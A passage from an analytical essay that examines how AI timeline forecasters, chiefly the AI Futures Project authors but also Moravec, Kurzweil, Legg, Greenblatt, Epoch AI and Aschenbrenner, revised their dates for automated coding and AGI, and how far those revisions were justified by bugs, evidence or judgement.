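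The rest of the delay, about 40% on the loose reading, comes from new judgements about inputs and method, including how fast chip supply and research staff will grow, which nobody can look up. A reader who disagrees with those judgements has no reason to accept that part of the delay, but should still accept the nine months from the bug.

### How the authors presented the change

The authors introduced the December model as a significant upgrade. In the opening paragraph, they said it gave later dates and attributed this largely to "being less bullish" about how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. This makes the later dates sound like the result of a change of opinion. The authors mention the bug and the unnoticed assumption about diminishing returns only near the end of the long post, where they compare the new model with the old one.

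They disclosed both mistakes there and said how much the bug mattered. Their response to titotal contains the full calculation, and a dated note on the AI 2027 site explains the bug at the point where it occurred. Early in the announcement, they also said that modelling improvements had changed their views more than new evidence had, so the later dates mostly don't reflect a slowdown in AI progress.

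"Upgrade" is a fair description, since corrections, strictly counted, make up only 15% of the revision. But the announcement would have been harder to misread if the authors had put the mistakes beside the headline figure of three to five years, because many readers stop after the opening and would have missed them.

The authors wrote in their response to titotal that errors of this size are normal in the field, and gave Davidson's model as an example. If they are right, the December model probably still contains undiscovered mistakes. They corrected one error in it on 8 January, nine days after publication, and the correction moved the new SC dates slightly later.

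### Lifland's allowance for mistakes

Lifland had expected something like this in April 2025, when he put his overall median for the SC at 2030. That was about a year and a half later than the December 2028 median from "benchmarks and gaps", the version he gave significantly more weight. He chose a later date to allow for possible flaws in the model and because other ways of forecasting pointed to later dates. In December he wrote that 2030 now looked "more right" to him.

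As a result, Lifland's overall forecast for coding moved less than the model did. The new model's SC median is about five years later than the old time-horizon version's and three and a half to four years later than that of "benchmarks and gaps". His overall median moved by only about two and a half years, even after allowing for the easier milestone.

His forecast for AGI moved by about a year more than that. In April, according to AI Futures Project, he got his AGI date by adding one year to his SC date, but by January the gap between his medians for the automated coder (AC) and AGI was about two and a half years. His allowance for mistakes applied only to the first stage, so it didn't cover this change in his view of what follows.

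By June, the corrected "benchmarks and gaps" model gave March 2030, almost exactly his original overall forecast. If he had added the year-and-a-half allowance to cover undiscovered mistakes of this kind, he could have left that forecast alone when Johnson found them. Instead, in July, he moved his AGI median two years later. He cited "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down, as only part of his reason.

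This is consistent if he thought the corrected model was likely to contain as many unknown mistakes as the original and so needed a fresh allowance. The interpolation bug was still in the code at that point, which suggests he was right to keep one. He made a similar adjustment to the new model in December. He said he was adding less for unknown mistakes this time because the authors had tested the new model much better, and he included an allowance for possible shortages of training data.

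Kokotajlo relied on the new model more heavily. He intuitively expected full automation of coding within five years, but he thought this intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, keeping its median and widening the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of AGI still not existing in 2050.

Lifland gave no calculation for his allowance of a year and a half, so nobody else could check it, and it is hard to say how much credit he deserves for it. A model that leaves out an obstacle gives too early a date, which is a general reason to expect mistakes in that direction. But a model can also leave out sources of speed, and in 2026 both men moved their dates earlier again.

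In April 2025, three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had already reached a later date without such an allowance. They put their own inputs into "benchmarks and gaps" and got a median of 2032, because they expected the steps between passing RE-Bench and a real SC to take much longer. For example, they estimated that learning to work without ready-made tests and precise instructions would take about 18 months at the 2024 rate of progress, compared with Lifland's 6 and Jurkovic's 3. Their overall median was 2033, close to Lifland's forecast for coding nine months later. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes the other forecasters as drifting towards its position during 2025.

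## The 2026 revisions back toward earlier dates

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026: in April, slightly in August, and sharply in November. Readers can judge such a revision by comparing it with what the author said beforehand would cause one. After the fact, a forecaster can nearly always find some evidence for a new date. Listing the relevant signals in advance makes this harder, and it lets readers notice if the author ignores a signal pointing the other way.

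### The signals Kokotajlo named in advance

Kokotajlo gave a list of this kind when the AI Futures Project released its rebuilt model in December 2025:

- **Time horizon.** He would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing at their current pace or faster.
- **Coding uplift.** Once he had a reliable trend, he would at least re-estimate the model's inputs to fit it, and he might rebuild the model around it.
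- **Revenue.** If AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, he would count that in favour of earlier dates. Growth of twofold or less would favour later ones.
- **Performance over time.** He wanted to know how steeply an AI's performance rises with the time it spends on a task, compared with a person's. This could move him a long way in either direction.

He thought the growth of time horizons would more likely than not slow within a year or two. In 2024, companies had begun rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. He expected them to be unable to keep expanding it so quickly once it took up most of their training computation.

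The list is useful but imprecise. Only the revenue signal has numbers, and Kokotajlo did not say how many months any signal would shift his forecast. The same post put the leading companies' revenue at about $20 billion and growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, so reaching the fourfold threshold would show that this trend had roughly continued, not that AI was doing better than expected.

### Grading the scenario in February

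On 12 February, before changing any dates, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the events of 2025 with their scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

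| Metric | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | a typical model run with a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 | 1.04 times that pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
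| Computing power | several predictions | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Speedup of AI software research | rising through 2025 | well behind |

The time horizon result depends on which version of the prediction is graded. The pace was 0.66 instead of 1.04 when measured against the faulty curve posted on the AI 2027 site.

The 65% also depends on how the authors averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred averaging by category because they were fairly sure how much computing power companies would have and much less sure what AI could do with it. That reason is sensible, and the choice doesn't seem self-serving, since it made their scenario look worse.

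The pace of progress affects the forecast date. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.7 years and happen in late 2027. At 84% it would happen in spring 2027, and at 58% in spring 2028. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved their estimate for the 65% pace from late 2027 to mid-2028.

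The research speedup lowered the average because, since publication, the authors had reduced their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their old estimate for the scenario's starting point.

As an invented example, suppose the scenario had the speedup rising from 1.1 to 1.3 during 2025, and the authors later concluded that it had risen from 1.02 to 1.1. Measured by level, the actual speedup ended the year where the scenario began, so it moved at 0% of the predicted pace. Measured by growth, it rose by 0.08 instead of the predicted 0.2, which is 40% of the predicted pace. The authors were right to say that reality was behind on this metric, but much of the shortfall came from the scenario starting too high, which does not show how fast the speedup was growing.

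Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario's descriptions and found most of them on pace. They could grade these more generously, because nobody can measure whether coding agents "function more like employees". But they recorded a clear miss on competition. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while they put the real lead at no more than two months.

They said they would watch uplift, revenue and valuations, time horizons and other benchmarks in 2026. By the end of that year, the scenario has a leading company with $55 billion in annualised revenue and AI speeding up software research 1.9 times. Their old and new models give different time-horizon targets for a world moving at the scenario's speed. The 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026 in the old model and about a year in the new one. A measured horizon of one month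 would therefore be ahead of schedule on the old model and far behind on the new one.

### April: faster measurements and a lower bar

On 2 April, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland had given mid-2032 as his overall median in December, so his move may have been closer to two years than a year and a half. Both men's medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) moved earlier by about a year and a half.

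Two inputs changed. Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of work to one.

The revised doubling time is based mostly on data. METR had released a new version of its test suite, which showed a faster trend than the old one, and three new models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) continued the rapid growth seen since 2024. The authors also reanalysed older results, which is a change of judgement about existing data. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon on judgement alone, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

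A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each change moved Kokotajlo's forecast. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and every doubling takes equally long. At 2,000 working hours to a year, three years of work is about 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old rate. Shortening the doubling time to four months saves 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one year saves another six. The superexponential growth in the group's model reduces both savings, especially the second, because lowering the requirement removes the last doublings, which are the shortest.

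Lifland's forecast also suggests that the data accounted for most of the revision. The group lists no cut in his required horizon, and he shortened the doubling time by less than Kokotajlo did, but his median still moved at least as much as Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo may have counted the evidence from Opus 4.6 twice. He concluded that horizons were growing faster partly because of the model's measured horizon, and that a shorter horizon would be enough because the model impressed him in general. Both changes are justified if the model was more useful than its horizon suggested. But if he was impressed by the same long coding tasks that METR had measured, he used the same evidence to change two inputs.

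The measurement was also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at Kokotajlo's new rate. Cotra pointed out that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that it more often has to guess how long the very long ones would take people. The best models could also do nearly every task in the test, which made it hard to tell them apart.

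Kokotajlo had said in December that continued fast growth would move his forecast earlier, so this part of the revision passes the check. But he had expected a slowdown within a year or two, and three months without one is only weak evidence against that. He already knew in December that recent doublings had taken about four months. By April he had mainly become more willing to assume that this pace would continue.

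The group gave three supporting reasons for the April update. First, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing tenfold a year. Second, the February grading pointed to an AC in 2028. Third, some company researchers the group respected still predicted automated AI research even sooner than the group did. The group gave these researchers' opinions little weight because many other researchers expect later dates. It still counted them as some evidence, because it would have had good reason to doubt an AC by 2029 if nobody at the companies expected one. But the researchers had held the same view in December, so their view was little reason to change the forecast in April.

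### August: extrapolating uplift and revenue

The August update changed the group's method more than its dates. The table gives overall medians for the AC, and the August figures come from the chart in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Brendan Halstead, the third author, published his own forecast for the first time in August.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range, August |
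|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | mid-2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

Some of the movement since April may come from the new condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

The group had wanted an alternative to time horizons partly because people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend is, which can lead to very different dates. Its preferred replacement is coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the authors extrapolate uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, and assume that it grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the simplest version works as follows:

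- Uplift is now 2, so the extra speed is 1.
- An AC corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the extra speed must reach 19.
- Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings.
- At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months.

If the count starts in mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time, within the range of evidence the authors discuss, shows which input matters most.

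| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Arrival of the AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Uplift is now 4 | September 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The end threshold, the hardest thing to set when forecasting with time horizons, hardly matters here. The main difficulty is measuring today's uplift. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, and Kokotajlo treats the 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR thought those results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The 4 comes from Anthropic's April survey of its own staff. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between these figures and also draws on researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made AI research staff 1.7 times as productive.

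Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on the Anthropic surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, about three and a half doublings in seven months. Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, so the calculation treats it as if it had arrived later, which lengthens the doubling time from two months to 3.5. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

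The authors accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate uplift, but argue that this distorts the growth rate only if the bias is increasing. However, the growth rate is sensitive to small errors in the first figure because it is so close to 1. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the corrected doubling time would be almost five months. The two surveys also covered different groups and used different averages. The earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean.

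The other new method relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The authors extend this relationship and guess the leading company's revenue when an AC arrives. Because they expect revenue growth to slow soon, they assume it is currently five to seven times a year.

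Estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the AC. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident because, he said, he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The authors admit in a footnote that "it's possible we were subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before he chose his.

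AI Futures Project deserves credit for disclosing this, but the agreement is weak evidence. All three methods feed into the same model, with the same forecasts of computing power and staff, and the same few people chose the uncertain inputs. Someone who already expects an AC in 2028 can easily find a revenue level that seems right for 2028. Agreement with forecasters who set the inputs without knowing the group's dates would be much stronger evidence.

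Kokotajlo also checked the model's forecast against the AI 2027 scenario. The authors now estimate that progress is running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Because of this check, he set his median one month earlier than the model's.

The rise from February's 65% does not necessarily mean AI progress had sped up. The authors had dropped several old predictions from the average, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been very slow. They also dropped compute predictions, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. Kokotajlo's calculation also left out the allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, which had delayed February's result by about half a year.

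Some of the August changes pointed towards later dates or slower progress. The old code treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. This made the forecast too early once AI began to speed up research noticeably, so the authors fixed it. They also added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very rapid progress after an AC less likely.

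By August, the group had used three of the four signals on Kokotajlo's December list.

| Signal named in December 2025 | Evidence cited in April and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Time horizon keeps growing as fast or faster | Doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, with no slowdown |
| A reliable trend in coding uplift | Staff surveys at Anthropic and a METR study |
| Revenue grows fourfold or more in 2026 | Anthropic's revenue growing tenfold a year |
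| Performance over time | None |

The evidence on time horizons matches the December list best. Kokotajlo rebuilt the model around uplift, as he had said he would, but with poorer evidence than he had wanted. In December he had wished for a high-quality study every six months over several years. The April evidence on revenue covered one company and only the first weeks of the year, so it could not yet decide a test about growth across 2026.

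Other reasons for moving the dates, such as the lower required horizon and the agreement between methods, were not on the list. Nobody can say in advance which model will impress them, so readers should give such reasons less weight.

### November: progress at twice the old speed

On 30 September, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would guess about a 50% chance of companies automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. This milestone corresponds to the group's superhuman AI researcher (SAR), at which point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had already given the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his testimony repeated an existing forecast. The date is later than his August median of November 2027 because that median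 was for coding alone.

Six weeks later, all the authors expected an SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. For Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, that was at least a year earlier than before. Lifland and colleagues also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The main cause was METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index that combines many benchmarks, and from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year. METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

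METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Speeding up progress that much takes more than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

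In AI 2027, AI does not speed up progress this much until five months later. As recently as August, the group had ranked the research speedup among the metrics furthest behind the scenario. The quick reversal partly reflects rapid progress and partly reflects how little anyone had known about the size of the speedup.

The group's own model had not anticipated it. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August version gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. The authors therefore tried several other ways to estimate when an SAR would arrive:

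| Method | Arrival of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

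Filtering the runs gives the earliest date but is the hardest method to trust. It keeps only a small, extreme group of simulations, in which AI's research taste in September 2026 typically already matches a median human researcher's. The predicted dates move later if the authors also require the May speedup to be only 1.2. Anyone who had believed the August model should also have suspected that METR's estimate was too high, since the model gave such a large speedup a low probability and the measurement was uncertain enough that the true speedup could easily have been smaller. The authors instead looked for errors in the model's inputs and structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

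METR's evidence was not on Kokotajlo's December list. In that post, he expected little evidence during the next year about how quickly AI would improve once it began automating research. But in February, he and Lifland said they would watch for studies of how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole, and METR's report was the most thorough of these so far. The November revision therefore responds to a kind of evidence they had named beforehand, although they had not said what result would change their forecast or by how much.

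Outsiders cannot fully check the report. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted its main findings but noted that Anthropic had redacted parts of it. According to 凤凰网, the redactions include the evidence for METR's conclusion that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes two objections to how forecasters used METR's findings, which Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed in an earlier explainer. One is that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to it than METR guessed, and the case for an SAR in 2027 is weaker. For example, if AI caused half of the extra speed instead of 80%, the speedup falls from 1.7 to about 1.45.

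The other objection concerns what happens after an SAR. METR studied the automation of AI research, but people with later dates often doubt that automating it would quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, because data from those fields may be slow to collect. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection applies to the 35% to 65% for TED-AI, not to the SAR forecast, because the TED-AI figure depends on the group's existing assumption that the last step, from an SAR to TED-AI, is short.

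## Other forecasters who revised their dates, and some who did not

Few forecasters explain their revisions in as much detail as Cotra and the AI Futures Project do. Some change a date with little explanation, and others keep the same date for decades.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040, which seems to be one of the largest revisions on record. But neither year appears in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), his own account of how his expectations changed. The dates he gives there are for hardware, when a certain kind of computer would match the brain's computing power.

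| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

Moravec gives a reason for each change. For his first date, he assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, and for his second, the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. When neither looked likely, he asked instead when ordinary computers would be powerful enough.

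He also changed how he measured the brain. In the 1980s, he estimated that a computer needs a billion operations per second to do the work of the retina, and multiplied that by 10,000 because the brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons. Later he compared volumes instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the multiplier is 100,000.

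Between Moravec's last two forecasts, the required computing power rose tenfold and the price of the machine fell tenfold, so a dollar had to buy 100 times as much computation. The date hardly moved, because computing costs had begun to fall faster in the 1990s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

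Moravec explained his hardware dates without calling any of the earlier ones a mistake. His 2004 account does not explain a move from 2010 to 2040. Readers of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, disagree about what it predicted. One thought it predicted that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, while another found only a forecast that personal computers would match the brain in 40 years, which would be 2028. Part of the 30-year delay may therefore come from comparing a date for hardware with a date for intelligence.

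The hardware forecast has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that a leading AI chip performed about 10^15 operations per second at the start of 2025 and cost about $40,000. At that price, $1,000 buys 2.5 × 10^13 operations per second, a quarter of Moravec's target with about five years to go. The comparison is rough because AI chips do simpler arithmetic than the general-purpose computers he had in mind.

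The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also started from the brain's computing power. By about 2000, both expected AGI in the late 2020s. More than two decades later, Kurzweil's date is still 2029 and Legg's is still 2028.

Keeping a date for that long can take a lot of new evidence. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2025, a 30% chance of arriving from 2025 to 2028, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. If 2025 begins without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 falls to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, and the median moves later. To keep the median at 2028, the forecaster needs other evidence that raises that chance back to 50%.

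Recent AI progress could easily have provided that evidence. But an unchanged date doesn't show whether its author has been paying attention, because someone who had not thought about the question since 2000 would also still say 2028. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates are still in the future, so nobody can yet say whether they were right.

### Greenblatt's changes of 2025 and 2026

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has twice revised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. At the beginning of 2025 he put it at about 25%. He lowered it to 15% after OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, then raised it to about 26% in spring 2026.

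He explained the first change in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the summer. Time horizons did grow faster, doubling about every 135 days instead of the historical 210, but they made no very large jump. He suspected that much of the gain came from one model, OpenAI's o3.

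Greenblatt expected AI time horizons to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, AI would take four years to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks. He thought automating research engineering would take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. Full automation by the start of 2029 would probably require AI to manage month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which means time horizons would have to double every 96 days. He gave that about a 25% chance.

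A commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. That objection looks stronger now than it did then, but Greenblatt based his argument on the whole year's trend, not just GPT-5.

It is also unclear how far he moved his median in 2025. In the GPT-5 post, he recalled starting the year with a 50% chance of full automation by the start of 2033. In another note that year, he recalled a starting median of January 2032 and said he had since moved it to January 2034. He warned that he had partly reconstructed the earlier figures.

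In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, Greenblatt extended METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026. The evidence had changed by February 2026, when METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, already close to Greenblatt's figure for the end of the year.

Greenblatt gave other reasons for his 2026 revision in a post for Redwood Research. Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He had also built a system in which AI agents worked on two very large software projects. He judged that the agents had done the equivalent of three months to a year of useful human work, though the code was poor.

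In the same post he admitted that he had been wrong to expect AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tests. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. He had overlooked that easy checking helps in two ways, because companies can train AI on such tasks more effectively and the AI can keep testing and repairing its own work. He also reported evidence for later dates, mainly that AI's judgement was poor in many fields and improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks.

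The faster growth in time horizons explains only part of Greenblatt's revision. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, a reader worked out that the new trend would bring reliable month-long tasks only about six months closer, while Greenblatt's median for automation seemed to have moved by two years. Some of that gap exists because his new median of early 2031 is for parity in AI research, which he considers a somewhat lower bar than full automation. The 26% is for full automation, so it is the better figure to compare with his older ones.

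The same turn in opinion surprised Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He was finishing the research for a video on why experts' dates were getting later when AI agents improved sharply. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he called the video possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

### Epoch AI's two models

Epoch AI released its *Direct Approach interactive model* of TAI timelines in May 2023, and the model's median has since moved about seven years earlier. The model uses a test of writing instead of Cotra's comparisons with the brain. It estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that can write roughly a paper's length of scientific text that human judges could not tell from a scientist's. It then compares this estimate with the effective compute that developers are likely to have each year.

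Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* recorded a median of 2036 from the Direct Approach model's 2023 inputs. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* gave a median of 2033. The model's page now gives 2029.

Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes on the page. In August 2023 it fixed a bug that had set the computation needed for TAI far too low in a small share of simulations. That October it raised its estimates of how fast spending and algorithms were improving. It had based its estimate of spending growth on the largest training runs, but decided that the trend across all significant runs was a better guide. This change of judgement about existing data probably accounts for much of the move towards earlier dates.

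The log records even reworded sentences, but it doesn't show how any change affected the median. Its last entry is from March 2024, so the log doesn't explain the move from 2033 to 2029, unless Convergence Analysis took its figure from an older version. The page's technical appendix still gives spending growth as roughly 34% to 91% a year, the range that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023. A determined reader could reconstruct the calculation from Epoch AI's published code, but most readers will see only the current date.

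Epoch AI warns that this date is not its authors' overall view. A model's output can differ greatly from an overall view. Hadshar ran the model with figures from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, who had taken part in a 2022 tournament, and it gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070. When the tournament's organisers asked the same group directly, the typical answer was under 4%.

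Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the method behind the model and has since left Epoch AI, moved his own forecast to a later date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) mentions him as an exception among forecasters, most of whom moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, but does not give his reasons.

Epoch AI's second model, introduced in *GATE* (March 2025), calculates how AI and the economy affect each other. The paper advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions. The AI Futures Project reports that the model gives 2034 for AGI when every input is set to its median. The model's estimate of the computation needed to automate all tasks comes from Cotra, so it is not independent of the biological anchors report.

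Three months later, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) called the model's result that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely, but they did not offer a new date. The model also implied that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Wiblin puts the industry's actual investment in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion. With realistic spending, the model would presumably give a date later than 2034.

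Potlogea and Ho had added three optional features to slow growth in the model, such as uncertainty among investors, and it still predicted explosive growth by the time AI could do every task. They were wary of adding more, because modellers who keep adding such features until a result looks reasonable may only be reproducing what they already believed. They concluded instead that AI could speed up growth more easily than they had thought.

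### Forecasts that other people grade

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Outsiders have since graded it several times. Nathan Delisle checked its figures for effective compute after one year and found them roughly right. A scorecard at the two-year mark rated eight predictions:

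- **On track:** AI overtaking college graduates at knowledge work, growth in effective compute, and growth in investment.
- **Wrong:** open models falling far behind those that companies keep private.
- **Undecided:** AGI by 2027, and a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- **Too early to grade:** an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence in the 2030s.

Whether the essay was wrong depends on how one reads it. The grader judged it wrong because open models were only three to six months behind the best private ones, but a commenter replied that the best models are still private. The grader had said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change the verdict.

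Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible," and the scorecard still listed 2027 as his date in mid-2026. Outsiders can grade what he wrote, but they can't tell what he believes now. If 2027 ends without AGI, it will still be hard to say how wrong he was, because "strikingly plausible" is not a probability.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. It gave no probability, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%. His own estimate was 6%. He proposed counting the prediction as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly cannot automate AI research, other remote scientific work or most remote office work. He also asked the people who made the prediction to admit it if they were wrong.

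### Who leaves a record

| Forecast | Old | New | Stated cause | Mistake admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, hardware to match the brain | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 | about 2030, for $1,000 | Higher estimate for the brain, faster fall in costs | No |
| Kurzweil, AGI | 2029 | 2029 | No change | No |
| Legg, AGI | 2028 | 2028 | No change | No |
| Greenblatt, full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 (2025 revision) | 25% | 15% | No large jump in progress | No |
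| Greenblatt, same forecast (2026 revision) | 15% | 26% | Stronger models, success on very large tasks | Yes |
| Direct Approach, median for TAI | 2036 | 2029 | Faster growth in spending and algorithms, among other changes | Yes, a bug |
| GATE, AGI | 2034 | No new date | None | No, but its makers rejected its growth forecast |
| Aschenbrenner, AGI | 2027 | Still listed as 2027 | None | No |

The last column is a poor guide to quality. Greenblatt could identify his mistake because he had written down a number that later evidence contradicted, and critics of AI 2027 could check its published code. An essay without a calculation cannot contain that kind of bug, and readers cannot find faulty reasoning in a forecast that gives no reasons.

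FutureSearch's comparison covers 15 forecasters, including itself and the forecasting site Metaculus, chosen because they had published at least two precise forecasts. Its author notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them. A sample like this overrepresents people who take forecasting seriously. Suppose 100 people predict a date, 20 later publish a new one with reasons, and the other 80 stop mentioning theirs. Anyone who studies the published revisions will find a reason for every change and may conclude that forecasters are careful, although 80 of the 100 explained nothing.

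Forecasters who never change their dates are also remembered selectively. People still discuss Kurzweil and Legg partly because their guess of the late 2020s now looks reasonable. Someone who held just as firmly to 2010 would have been wrong, and few people would now remember the forecast.

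## Testing whether a forecaster's revisions were predictable

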